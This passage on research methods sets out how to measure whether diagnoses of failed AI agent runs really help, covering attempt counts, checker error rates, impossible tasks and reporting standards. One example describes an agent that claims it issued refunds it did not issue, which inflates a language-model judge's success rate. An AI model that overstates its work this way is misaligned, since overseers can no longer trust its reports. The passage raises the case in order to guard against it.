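Many papers report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, one coding agent had a pass@1 of 34.4% and a pass@5 of 52.9%. A useless diagnostic method would therefore appear to raise success by 18.5 percentage points if it were given five attempts and the control only one.

The bias can also go the other way. In *Repair or Resample?*, the blind reruns had three attempts and the restarts at suspicious events had one. The restarts still did better, but the unequal number of attempts makes the size of their advantage hard to interpret. Readers need both attempt counts to tell which method a comparison is biased toward.

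Experimenters who have run each condition several times can calculate both measures. If an agent succeeds in c of m continuations, the estimated chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k continuations out of m. For two successes in five continuations, pass@1 is 40% and pass@3 is 90%. Pass@3 describes a system that can recognise which attempt worked. If the shop can't tell a correct refund from a wrong one without asking the customer, pass@1 is the relevant figure.

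### Asking the diagnoser again

The intervals discussed so far treat each diagnosis as fixed, but a language model may diagnose the same failure differently the next time. When Canale and Soulis had GPT-6 Luna diagnose their 62 failures a second time, it chose the same step in 74% of them. Its average causal repair hardly changed (+37.1 points, then +33.5), but the results for individual failures differed by 21 points on average. Some of that difference may be noise from the continuations. With a reworded prompt, the average was +30.6 points, a difference that could also be due to chance.

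A study that has a tool diagnose each failure only once can estimate the tool's average performance fairly well, but it doesn't show how reliably the tool would handle a particular failure. Even a lead of a few points over another tool's average might disappear if both tools ran again.

An experimenter could request five diagnoses and run one continuation from each, instead of running five continuations from one diagnosis. The number of continuations with a fix stays the same, and the average reflects the tool's usual range of diagnoses. But if the diagnoses name different steps, each step needs its own placebo, so the number of control runs may grow.

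### Wrong verdicts and impossible tasks

Checkers make mistakes fairly often, even though they are treated as the source of truth. *Veritas* (2026), a system for generating checkers, includes an audit of existing ones. In Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark whose checkers are programs, 27 of 82 audited checkers accepted a wrong result or rejected a correct one. In MCP-Atlas, the language model used as a judge changed its verdict on identical input in 72 of 500 tasks.

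If a checker makes the same mistakes in both conditions, the measured effect shrinks:

measured effect = true effect × (1 − a − b)

where a is the share of failures that the checker wrongly accepts and b is the share of successes that it wrongly rejects. With a at 5% and b at 10%, a true gain of 30 points would appear as 25.5.

A fix can produce a false gain by changing how often the checker is wrong. Suppose a hint makes the shop's agent claim more confidently that it has issued the refund, but the agent still issues it only 20% of the time. If a language-model judge then wrongly accepts 15% of the failures instead of 5%, the hint will seem to raise the success rate by 8 points. Checking the order database instead would avoid this.

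Selecting failed runs also concentrates the checker's mistakes. If the agent handles 80 of 100 refunds correctly and the checker wrongly rejects 10% of those, the set of "failures" contains 20 real ones and 8 runs with nothing to repair. The control accounts for the recoveries of those 8 runs, but they still take up places in the sample. Rerunning the checker on the same final state would reveal verdicts that change at random, and a person could review a sample for mistakes the checker makes consistently.

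Some tasks are impossible to pass legitimately, for example because the tests require a file name that the instructions never mention. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a set of coding tasks, repaired or removed 480 of the original 731. If 20% of the failures in a closed-loop test come from impossible tasks, a diagnosis that raises the success rate on the others by 25 percentage points will appear to raise it by only 20.

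One way to find such tasks is to run a known correct solution under the same limits as the agent. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), which describes an audit of the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench, requires this solution to pass reliably within the benchmark's time and resource limits. The audit also tests whether the checker accepts other valid solutions and rejects invalid ones.

Having a language model sort the failures is faster but can introduce another bias. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, human annotators' agreement on whether the agent or the task was at fault was 0.93, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best automated judge reached 0.83, but weaker models too often attributed the agent's failures to the task. Using such a model to decide which tasks to remove would also discard some genuine agent failures, and the measured recovery rate would probably rise if those were harder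 to repair.

Experimenters should decide which tasks to exclude before they see the rerun results, and report results with and without those tasks. They shouldn't exclude a task just because no tool repaired it, since the task may just be hard.

### Missing and invalid diagnoses

A diagnostic tool sometimes gives no answer or names a step that doesn't exist. Leaving out such cases, as the DoVer experiments did, favors tools that skip difficult failures. Canale and Soulis gave invalid answers a causal repair of zero. All 14 invalid answers occurred because a model reached its output limit before answering, and seven came from Gemini 3.8 Flash. That model ranked fourth with +47.1 points, but would have ranked first with +53.1 if only its valid answers had counted.

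A score of zero suits causal repair because it means the tool did no better than the placebo. The equivalent in a study that reports recovery rates is to give the failure the same plain retry as the control. Counting it as unrepaired would be too harsh, since the shop's developers could still rerun the refund without a diagnosis.

Reruns can also end without a result. *Repair or Resample?* counts crashes as failed repairs, which is a sensible default because a fix can cause a crash or use up the agent's remaining steps. But if a service outage unrelated to the fix interrupts a run, the experimenter can repeat the run, provided the same rule applies to the control.

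Dropping unfinished runs can be unintentionally misleading. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), 42% of agent configurations finished in some runs and not in others. The paper cautions that a ranking based only on completed runs may depend on which ones were completed.

### What a study should report

- The number of failures, how many tasks and agents they came from, and how the experimenters selected them.
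- The control's restart point, and the attempts, steps and tokens allowed in each condition.
- The number of diagnoses per failure and continuations per diagnosis.
- How many failures recovered under both conditions, only one, or neither. With repeated continuations, the success rates for each failure.
- The difference between conditions, with a 95% interval that treats related runs as a group.
- The smallest difference the study had an 80% chance of detecting.
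- Every comparison made, with p-values corrected for their number.
- All missing diagnoses, crashes and timeouts, and how they affected the score.
- The checker's estimated error rate, and results with and without defective tasks.
- For restarts, how closely restored runs match live ones.
- For lasting changes, the number of candidate fixes tried and the regressions on held-out tasks.
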